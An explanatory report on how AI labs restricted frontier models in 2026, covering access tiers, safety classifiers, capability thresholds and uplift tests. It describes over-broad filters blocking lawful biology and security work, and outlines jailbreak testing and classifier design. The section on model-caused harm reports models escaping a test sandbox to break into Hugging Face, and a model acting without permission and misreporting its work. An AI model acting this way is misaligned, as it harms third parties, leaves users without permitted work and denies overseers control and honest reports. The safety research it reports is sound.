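# Why closed AI labs restrict their newest models, and what it costs developers

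## Closed models, open weights and what a developer can be denied

Large language models are computer programs that take in text and produce text, such as answers, reports and working software. The companies that make the strongest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, usually run them on computers they control and sell access rather than giving customers the program itself. In 2026 they tightened the conditions on that access. Anthropic sells one version of its top model to everyone, with filters that block much cybersecurity and biology work, and keeps a less filtered version for organisations it has vetted. OpenAI and Google have made comparable arrangements for security work. The companies give safety as their main reason, though competition, scarce computing capacity and government pressure also play a part. Much of the burden falls on the people who build on the models. Whether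 a company can impose such conditions depends on where the model runs and who has a copy of it.

### How a closed model reaches its users

A language model's core is its weights, the billions of numbers, fixed during training, that turn an input text into a prediction of the text that should follow. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model. The company that makes a closed model, usually called the lab, keeps the weights on its own servers or those of a cloud company it has licensed, and everyone else uses the model through a service the lab controls. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic sells to the general public, runs on Anthropic's own platform and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

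Most people use such a model through a chat window. Developers, the people and firms that build software or do research with a model, more often use the API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another over the internet in a fixed format. Each request includes the name of the model, the text, a few settings such as the maximum length of the answer, and a secret key that identifies the account.

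The lab's server first checks the key, the account's permissions and its remaining allowance. On the newest models, a safety classifier (a separate, smaller AI system) may then check the request and block it. If the request passes, the server splits the text into tokens (short pieces of words) and the model produces its answer one token at a time. A classifier may also check the answer and stop it partway through. The server returns the result, counts the tokens for the bill and logs the request. The log may contain only the token count, or the full text of the request and answer. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a 10,000-token request with a 2,000-token answer costs 16 cents.

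These steps all happen outside the developer's machine, so the lab can add a filter, replace a model or close an account overnight. The developer learns of the change from the responses to their requests, or from an announcement if the lab makes one.

### What changes when the weights are public

Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model's weights, run them and alter them, subject to the licence. The steps of serving a request are much the same as for a closed model, but they run on a machine the developer owns or rents, which has a filter or a log only if the developer installs one. The maker can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but anyone who has the weights can train it further and weaken those refusals.

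Once a maker releases a model's weights, it cannot recall copies, see what people do with them or fix faults in those already downloaded. It can still enforce the licence in court, but only after a breach and only against people it can find.

Large models need expensive hardware, so many developers rent an open-weight model from a hosting firm, which has its own accounts, logs and terms of use. If that firm restricts them, they can switch to another host that runs exactly the same weights. How useful this is depends on how closely open-weight models match closed ones in ability.

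### Six places to restrict use

A lab that runs the server can restrict a developer at six points, and each looks different from the programmer's chair.

| What the lab restricts | What the programmer sees |
|---|---|
| Who may have an account | The key fails, or a model stays unavailable until the lab approves an application |
| Which model version | A request that worked last month returns an error |
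| Which subjects | A refusal, or an answer from a different model than the one requested |
| What data the lab keeps | Nothing in the code; a contract term says how long prompts stay on file |
| Which region | The same code works in one country and fails in another |
| How much use | An error that tells the program to wait, or a charge for extra credits |

The account check can require much more than a credit card. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security specialists. To get access, individuals had to verify their identity on a website and companies had to ask their OpenAI representative (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Only the highest of several verification levels unlocked the model.

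Version limits are the most ordinary of the six and often have nothing to do with safety. On 30 October, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced that a faster mode of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would end on 30 November, after which requests for it would return an error. Developers who read the notice could prevent the error by changing a line of code, but programs that nobody maintained would break.

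Limits on subject matter have only recently become this broad. Fable 5.2's classifiers block penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weak points), the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most of Anthropic's applications automatically pass a blocked request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Developers on the API have to set up this fallback themselves, and without it they presumably get no answer to a blocked request.

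Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement of 9 June, introduced a data-retention rule that business customers had not faced before. Anthropic would keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic that came through another company's cloud. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, and would then need to buy credits until Anthropic had enough computing capacity. API customers, who pay by the token, had full access from the first day.

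Access came to depend on region within the same month. Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June after a directive from the US government, and later restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations", according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Developers can also request a regional restriction themselves, paying 10% more per token to run Fable 5.2 only on machines in the United States.

### Four things a developer wants

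From here on, "developer freedom" means four things developers want: to use a model for any lawful purpose, to know which model is answering, to keep their data private, and to keep their access. This list makes it easier to judge what a restriction takes away, but none of the four is a general legal right. Developers have whatever the contract grants, and the lab usually writes the contract.

Lawful scope is the part that subject filters cut into most directly. Penetration testing is legal when the owner of the system has agreed to it and a crime when the owner has not, yet the request to the model can be word for word the same. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, describes the result: restrictions aimed at attackers also block legitimate security work. A classifier that sees only text cannot check whether the owner consented. The lab can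 therefore block the whole subject, tolerate some misuse, or find out who is asking. The third course leads to trusted access programmes, in which vetted people or organisations get a model with some safeguards lifted. (A safeguard is any measure that limits what a released model will do, or for whom.)

Knowing which model answers matters most to people who measure a model's performance. Suppose a firm tests Fable on a thousand of its own tasks, and the service passes eighty of them to an older model. The results then cover both models, and the firm can't tell how good Fable is unless it knows which eighty tasks the older model answered. Anthropic promised at the June launch to tell users whenever a fallback occurred, and in its early data more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. But at launch it sent most requests on biology and chemistry to the older model, Opus, so a biology company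 could pay for access to Fable and get most of its answers from Opus.

Privacy concerns arise over the data a developer sends, such as unpublished source code, a client's contracts and perhaps patients' records. Many business customers had grown used to zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider stores neither prompts nor answers. Metz reported in November, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that Anthropic had expected its 30-day retention rule to "be unpopular". By then the company was rolling out an early version of a system that lets enterprise customers hold the records on their own cloud service, though they must still keep them for 30 days. OpenAI offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. A developer who runs an open-weight model on its own hardware does not need to ask either company for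 zero retention.

Continuity means that a product built on a model in spring still works in autumn. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on a Tuesday and suspended it that Friday. Anyone who had moved a product to it in those three days had to move it back. Such sudden withdrawals are rare, and planned retirements with notice are a routine part of using any online service, but in both cases the developer has no copy of the model. A developer who has downloaded a model can keep using it even if its maker withdraws it, though it may fall behind its rivals.

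Open weights give developers most of what is on this list almost automatically, and the licence is the main legal limit on what they can do with the model. But developers then have to pay for the hardware, keep the system secure and answer for what it does. For many firms, a closed model that excludes some subjects is still the better purchase, particularly if they never work on those subjects.

### From GPT-2 to the releases of 2026

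*Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called Fable 5's limits on users unprecedented. That seems fair as a description of their breadth, since Anthropic's earlier classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. But labs had held models back before. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full weights that November. In June 2020 it offered the much larger GPT-3 through an API without publishing the weights.

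In 2026, labs again delayed general access to some models and permanently reserved a version of others. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cyber-defence companies in late October and opened it widely on 10 November, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to customers in Daybreak, its access programme for security work, with ordinary subscribers to follow, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Most developers wait a few weeks in such cases. OpenAI objected even to that kind of delay in June, when a government access process led to the limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that the process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them.

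A reserved version has no such end date. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Anthropic gives them two names because the safeguards differ. It offers Fable to all users and Mythos to organisations that apply for it (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI goes further and trains its Cyber models separately, to improve their security skills and make them refuse less. Google lets vetted defenders use Gemini 4 Argon with the cyber guardrails off. A lab can also sell a model's ability without selling direct access to the model. Claude Enterprise customers outside the vetting programme can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic decides what else the model may do for them.

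The table lists the year's main releases under such conditions and the general releases that followed in the autumn. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) covers Anthropic's two September releases. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announces Google's October release, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) describes the most recent entry.

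| Date (2026) | Model | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | A limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software |
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| April | GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI, for the life sciences) | Approved life-science customers |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Everyone, with some subjects blocked; suspended on 12 June, later restored |
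| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Existing Mythos partners, with selected biology researchers to follow; also suspended on 12 June |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | A limited preview group; wider release in July |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable: everyone. Mythos: vetted partners |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Daybreak customers first, then Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users |
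| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | A few approved customers at the highest Daybreak level, then all customers at that level |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable: everyone. Mythos: vetted organisations |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Developers and businesses, and consumers on the $100-a-month plan |
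| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and developers through the API |

A generally released model can still be more restricted than the one before it. GPT-6.2 Astra costs less than its predecessor but has stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI warned may constrain some vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). The version between the two, GPT-6.1 Astra, is missing from the table because OpenAI held it back in September. The company's stated concern was the model's own conduct, which was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

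## Misuse and misbehaviour: the safety reasons for restricting a model

Labs give two safety reasons for restricting a model. One is that a customer might misuse it to break into computers or build a weapon. The other is that the model itself might misbehave, which is why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Fear of misuse explains most of the filters and vetting that developers face.

### The misuse argument

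Anthropic set out its version of the argument in August, when it explained why it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) covers only biology, but the reasoning carries over to cybersecurity with few changes:

1. The model gives uplift, meaning that it lets someone do harm they could not do with the help of other sources.
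2. Some people who could get access want to do that harm.
3. Their requests can look just like those of legitimate users, because much of the knowledge is dual use (it serves research and defence as well as attack).
4. The worst outcome would be so costly that even a small chance of it matters.
5. So the lab should limit what the model does, who may use it, or both.

Labs can test uplift more directly than the other steps, which depend more on judgement. The results of uplift tests differ a good deal between cybersecurity and biology.

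Some users mean harm. In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It said it had also disrupted an actor linked to Iran that tried to get targeting recommendations for US naval forces, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. These are the company's own accounts, and the attempts do not show that Claude would have given anyone an ability they lacked. Anthropic also worries about governments, since US intelligence agencies believe that several probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. But filters are a weak defence against a government. In June Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example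 by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority. The filters probably matter most against people who have some skill and money but no intelligence service.

Some requests are dual use, meaning that the same help could serve legitimate or harmful work, though many are not. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. As with penetration testing, the wording of a request does not show what the person intends, so models can refuse to help defenders. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, asked Anthropic's models for help fighting off an attack, and they refused. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the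 company had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead.

A question about one's own blood test, however, is easy to tell from weapons work, and Fable 5's first filter caught many such questions too. Anthropic knew the filter was too broad but launched with it because a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It narrowed the filter in August. Some of what users lost before then therefore resulted from the earlier launch and had little to do with real ambiguity in their requests.

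The cost of the worst outcome matters because of how it combines with probability. A restriction is worth having if

Δp × H > C

where Δp is how much the restriction lowers the chance of a catastrophe, H is the harm the catastrophe would do, and C is what the restriction costs legitimate users. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose H is $200 billion. If a filter lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand, it is worth up to $200 million a year to society. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, it is worth $200,000, and the burden on biologists alone could easily be greater. Labs mostly describe the risk in words such as "low" and "very low", which do not settle which of these cases applies. Δp also shrinks if the attacker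 can get the same help from another model (the question of marginal risk). Anyone who assumes a large enough Δp can use this argument to justify almost any restriction.

Restricting a model also has different drawbacks in cybersecurity and biology. A software maker can patch a flaw that a model finds, so keeping a strong model from defenders also weakens security. A new pathogen has no comparably quick fix. This is a reason for stricter limits in biology, even where the evidence that models help people cause harm is weaker.

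### Written thresholds and who applies them

Labs set thresholds in advance and test new models against them to decide when a model needs such limits. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, both of which are company policies. The table gives the thresholds that matter most for the restrictions of 2026. "CB" stands for chemical and biological.

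| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High, cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Safeguards against misuse before release, stronger security, and safeguards against the model's own conduct before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
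| Critical, cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which must then cover development as well as release |
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them | Filters that work in real time, control over who gets exemptions, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and security against theft of the weights |
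| CB-2 (Anthropic) | Replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon | Anthropic has not judged a model to have crossed it, but added broad biology filters when Mythos 5 came close |

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as if it meets CB-1, though it wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model does. This is a sensible way to handle doubt about a dangerous ability, but it means that developers can face restrictions based on a threshold that nobody has shown the model to have reached.

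OpenAI and Anthropic also judge themselves, although outside testers contribute evidence. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, staff experts report their findings to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision.

Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 this spring. In April, it covered any model that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests, conceded that on a very literal reading many models already gave such help, and said the company would probably revise the policy. By June, the test was whether a model could stand in for a world-leading specialist.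 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not, though it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

The change may well have been a fair correction, since a threshold that many harmless models cross is useless as a warning. But Anthropic made it just before a model came close to the threshold, and without needing anyone else's agreement. OpenAI has been rewriting its own framework since August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

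### Cybersecurity: uplift that testers have seen

The year's most drastic restriction was Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale. No threshold triggered it, and Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. Anthropic had used an early version internally since 24 February, and found that the model could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's maker does not know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It therefore released the model only to its small group of partners, who could use it only for cybersecurity.

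The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in a later round. With so few attempts, the improvement could partly be luck, but even three complete runs show that the model could carry out a long attack, which is harder than finding a single flaw. They do not show that it would succeed against a real company whose security staff notice an intruder and respond.

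OpenAI reached a similar point in the summer. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it announced, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had reached it, the first of the company's models to do so. The evidence came from several kinds of test:

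- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working exploits for known flaws.
- Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript code. These had become public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
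- With experts directing the test, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the V8 results come from a version with looser safeguards than ordinary customers get. But other people can check some of the evidence, because they can test whether a browser flaw exists. OpenAI said it was reporting the two previously unknown V8 flaws to V8's maintainers. The evidence that the model could help attackers is therefore fairly strong, at least for those who know enough to use what it finds.

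OpenAI's response is harder to assess because the company both set the standard and decided when it had met it. Its framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules and continued the rest. It judged the new safeguards sufficient on 1 September and began the release two days later. A small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions first, and vetted customers later got more access through programmes such as the one for GPT-6 Cyber.

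One of the safeguards is training the model to refuse. On a set of jailbreak tests (inputs designed to get around the safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from repeated attempts explains why OpenAI also uses classifiers and checks on suspicious accounts for requests that get past the model, and why it adds vetting for the most dangerous functions.

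### Biology: strong models and thinner evidence

Researchers cannot directly test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, so they test parts of the work on harmless material.

For one such test, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The test used adeno-associated virus, a harmless virus whose protein shell (the capsid) can carry a gene into a patient's cells. Dyno supplied 1,000 unpublished versions of the shell, each with a short piece inserted into its sequence. Some of these insertions stop the shell from assembling, and the model had to estimate the probability that each version would still form a working shell. It got no labelled examples from the test set and could submit its answers only once. The score measures how often a model ranks a working shell above a failed one, so guessing would earn about 0.5. Anthropic compared the results with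 those of ESM-2, an AI system trained on protein sequences.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had the highest median score of the models tested under all five sets of conditions. Older models scored worse when given training data from a different type of the virus, while Mythos 5's scores held steady. The sequences were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised the answers. But every Anthropic model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward beat the ESM-2 baseline, including models that Anthropic sold without the new biology filters. Beating the baseline therefore cannot by itself explain why Fable 5 needed the filters. Anthropic says the skill is necessary for designing viruses but not sufficient, because someone would still have to make the virus and get it to do what they want.

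Anthropic considered another exercise the strongest sign that Mythos 5 was near CB-2. Six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs produced better plans than all three specialist pairs, which suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise, though six pairs are very few. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no pair worked without the model to test this.

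In a separate exercise, five teams tried to plan a biological catastrophe with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps when examined closely. The model tended to choose designs that were too complicated, and it sometimes made mistakes that would have ruined the work.

All of these results concern knowledge and planning, but making a weapon also takes laboratory skill. A randomised trial with 153 novices tested whether AI helps with that. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those who could use AI models from mid-2025, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people compared with five.

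The trial is good evidence that a chatbot of that period could not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It can't rule out a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the number of people who succeeded from five to ten, a trial of this size could easily have failed to distinguish the increase from chance. Mythos 5 is also much stronger than any model the participants could use, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with models from 2026. Using this trial to argue that the restrictions on today's models are unnecessary therefore assumes that a year of progress made no difference in the laboratory. A trial with novices is also weak evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams that already include scientists.

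Outside reviewers examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, the September model, and agreed that it probably did not cross CB-2, but they criticised how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that one test, which involved designing RNA sequences, had understated the model's ability. Human participants had up to three hours, while the model was limited to about $50 worth of text at Anthropic's prices. The reviewers estimated that this gave the humans two to ten times the model's resources. Their main complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had let outsiders examine the model for other dangers. Their own review does not fill that gap, because they saw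 only what Anthropic published.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the November model does not cross CB-2, but complains that such decisions are "ultimately a function of vibes". He wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed the line. In one exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model, yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. It is hard to say in advance how high that score must be for the model to count as a replacement for an expert.

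The biology restrictions are based more on how bad the worst outcome would be than on proof that a model makes it more likely. That can still justify caution, since the first proof could be an attack. But biologists have lost a great deal of lawful use, and the evidence for restricting them is weaker than the evidence for restricting security researchers. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to narrow the filters quickly and let others check its tests.

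### When the model itself causes the harm

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that it has since deactivated. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though no user had asked them to. OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until a week later, according to Forlini.

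*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards, the ones in place when ordinary customers use its models, for the test. The company later tested those safeguards on the case and believes they would have prevented the attack. If that is right, customers were in less danger than the incident suggests. But this does little to solve the wider problem, because labs have to switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do.

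OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company responded by pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and monitoring far more of its models' work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. A month earlier, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping a user do harm, as low.

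Whether newer models behave better depends on the test. OpenAI built one from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued these targets in 56% of runs that imitated the original conditions, while Astra never did. But the UK's AISI found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain, in simulations that touched no real systems, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had worked hard on the kind of failure that its own test measured, but the AISI result suggests that the improvement did not carry over to every other situation.

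OpenAI then shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint, citing a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, meaning that it kept working when a task became difficult (CBS News). Developers want that persistence in an agent that writes software overnight, but it can also lead the agent to look for a way around a rule that stops it from finishing. OpenAI now requires what it calls safety cases and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it accepts in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that this slows its releases.

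Vetting users does little about this danger. A hospital's security team could pass a check on identity and purpose, give the model a proper task, and still have it break into a supplier's network to finish the job. In the Hugging Face case the user was OpenAI, which knew more about the models than any customer could. OpenAI's framework lists trusted access as a safeguard against malicious users, and its separate safeguards against a misaligned model include good training, oversight of what the model does, and limits on the systems it can reach. Trusted access can make an accident worse, because approved customers get the strongest abilities with fewer filters.

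So the remedies have to apply to honest customers too. A lab can keep the model from everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or monitor it while it works. For Astra, OpenAI uses classifiers that examine the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops. OpenAI warned that this could interrupt long-running jobs with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Developers can't avoid these interruptions by proving who they are, because the model's actions trigger them.

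## How safety filters work and why they block harmless requests

Safety classifiers have to screen each request while the user waits, usually without information about who sent it or why. Anthropic has described the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 in enough detail to trace a single request through them.

### One request through Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's safety classifiers check requests for a few subjects: offensive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs) and some kinds of AI development. They check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and Claude's memory of earlier conversations, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. So if a developer uploads a server log and asks why a login page keeps rejecting valid passwords, a line of attack code in the log could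 trigger a block even though the question is harmless.

If a classifier flags the request, or the answer while Fable is writing it, Fable stops. In Anthropic's own apps, an Opus model then takes over in the same conversation. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Fable may then stop again, because the text that caused the first block is still in the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can reword the message.

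When a filter blocks a request made through the API, the server reports success, not an error, and gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. If the block came before any output, the answer is empty, and software that checks only for error codes could continue with an empty answer. The response usually names a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", which tells the developer which classifier reacted. The same stop reason also appears when the model itself declines a request because of its training, and the category distinguishes the two cases, according to Anthropic's billing guide.

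Developers who want a fallback can let Anthropic choose the replacement model or list up to three of their own. The response includes the name of the model that answered. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send further requests in that conversation straight to the replacement, which avoids an attempt that would probably fail again. Anthropic recommends no fallback for one category of blocked requests. Many developers ask a model to write out its reasoning before its answer, and Fable's classifiers can wrongly flag this as an attempt to copy the model. Anthropic advises changing the prompt in these cases.

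Anthropic also charges for some requests that its filters block before the model produces any output. It charges if the category is biology, AI development or the extraction of reasoning, but not if it is cybersecurity. It says that charging disrupts people who probe the filters on a large scale, and that these three categories had the fewest false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks) as of September. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked this way pays for both the blocked request and the fallback model's answer.

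### How a lab builds a classifier

Anthropic published its method in early 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and allowed content. For chemical weapons, for example, the constitution forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the allowed list, the classifier would learn to treat anything resembling chemistry as suspicious.

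A language model without safety training then writes thousands of requests and answers for the categories on both lists. The researchers produce more examples by translating these, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques, and they add ordinary harmless requests. They train a language model, called a classifier, on the labelled examples to score how likely any text is to be harmful. In the 2025 system, one classifier scored the request, and another rescored the answer after every token so that it could stop the main model partway through a sentence.

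The lab blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.9 blocks only the text that the classifier rates as very likely to be harmful, so some attacks get through. Lowering it to 0.2 stops more attacks but also blocks many more harmless requests. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so to reduce both, the lab needs a classifier that better separates harmful text from harmless text.

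In Sharma and colleagues' own tests, a cautious setting blocked too many requests to be usable in a product. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all such questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

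The improved version covered only chemical weapons and had new thresholds and a longer list of allowed content. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. However, people had spent their 3,000 hours attacking the earlier version, which refused nearly half of all requests and was impractical to sell. False positives also depended on the filter's scope, and came to about 1.74% of traffic when the team applied the improved method to the whole range of weapons.

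A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, dealt with the cost and with a weakness. The older system judged the request and the answer separately, so an attacker could hide a meaning that only became clear from the two together. The new one reads them together, but doing so for all traffic with a full-sized classifier would have cost half as much again as the old system. The team therefore split the work into two stages:

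1. A "linear probe" checks every exchange. It is a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed while producing its text, so it costs almost nothing.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

It does little harm if the probe flags too many requests, because a flag only leads to a second check. In a December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to that check. The system blocked nothing during the trial but recorded what it would have blocked, which was 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing of the single-stage version. Testers attacked it for about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

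Under comparable conditions, the new system refused about a third fewer requests than the older one: 0.05%, against 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison. The almost eightfold fall from 0.38% to 0.05% comes mostly from comparing rates measured under different conditions. A version with two stages but no probe refused even less, 0.036%, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fuller classifiers did. The new design mainly provided better protection at a small fraction of the cost.

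These figures come from a narrow filter for weapons questions on a weaker model. Anthropic calls Fable 5's classifiers an extension of that work that covers more. If the technique can work while blocking only one request in 2,000, then most of the blocks Fable's users ran into in June were probably due to how much Anthropic made the classifiers cover and how cautiously it set them.

### The deliberate safety margin

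Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak, because someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material that was probably safe anyway.

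For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published the categories it uses to train the classifiers:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power plant, moving stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
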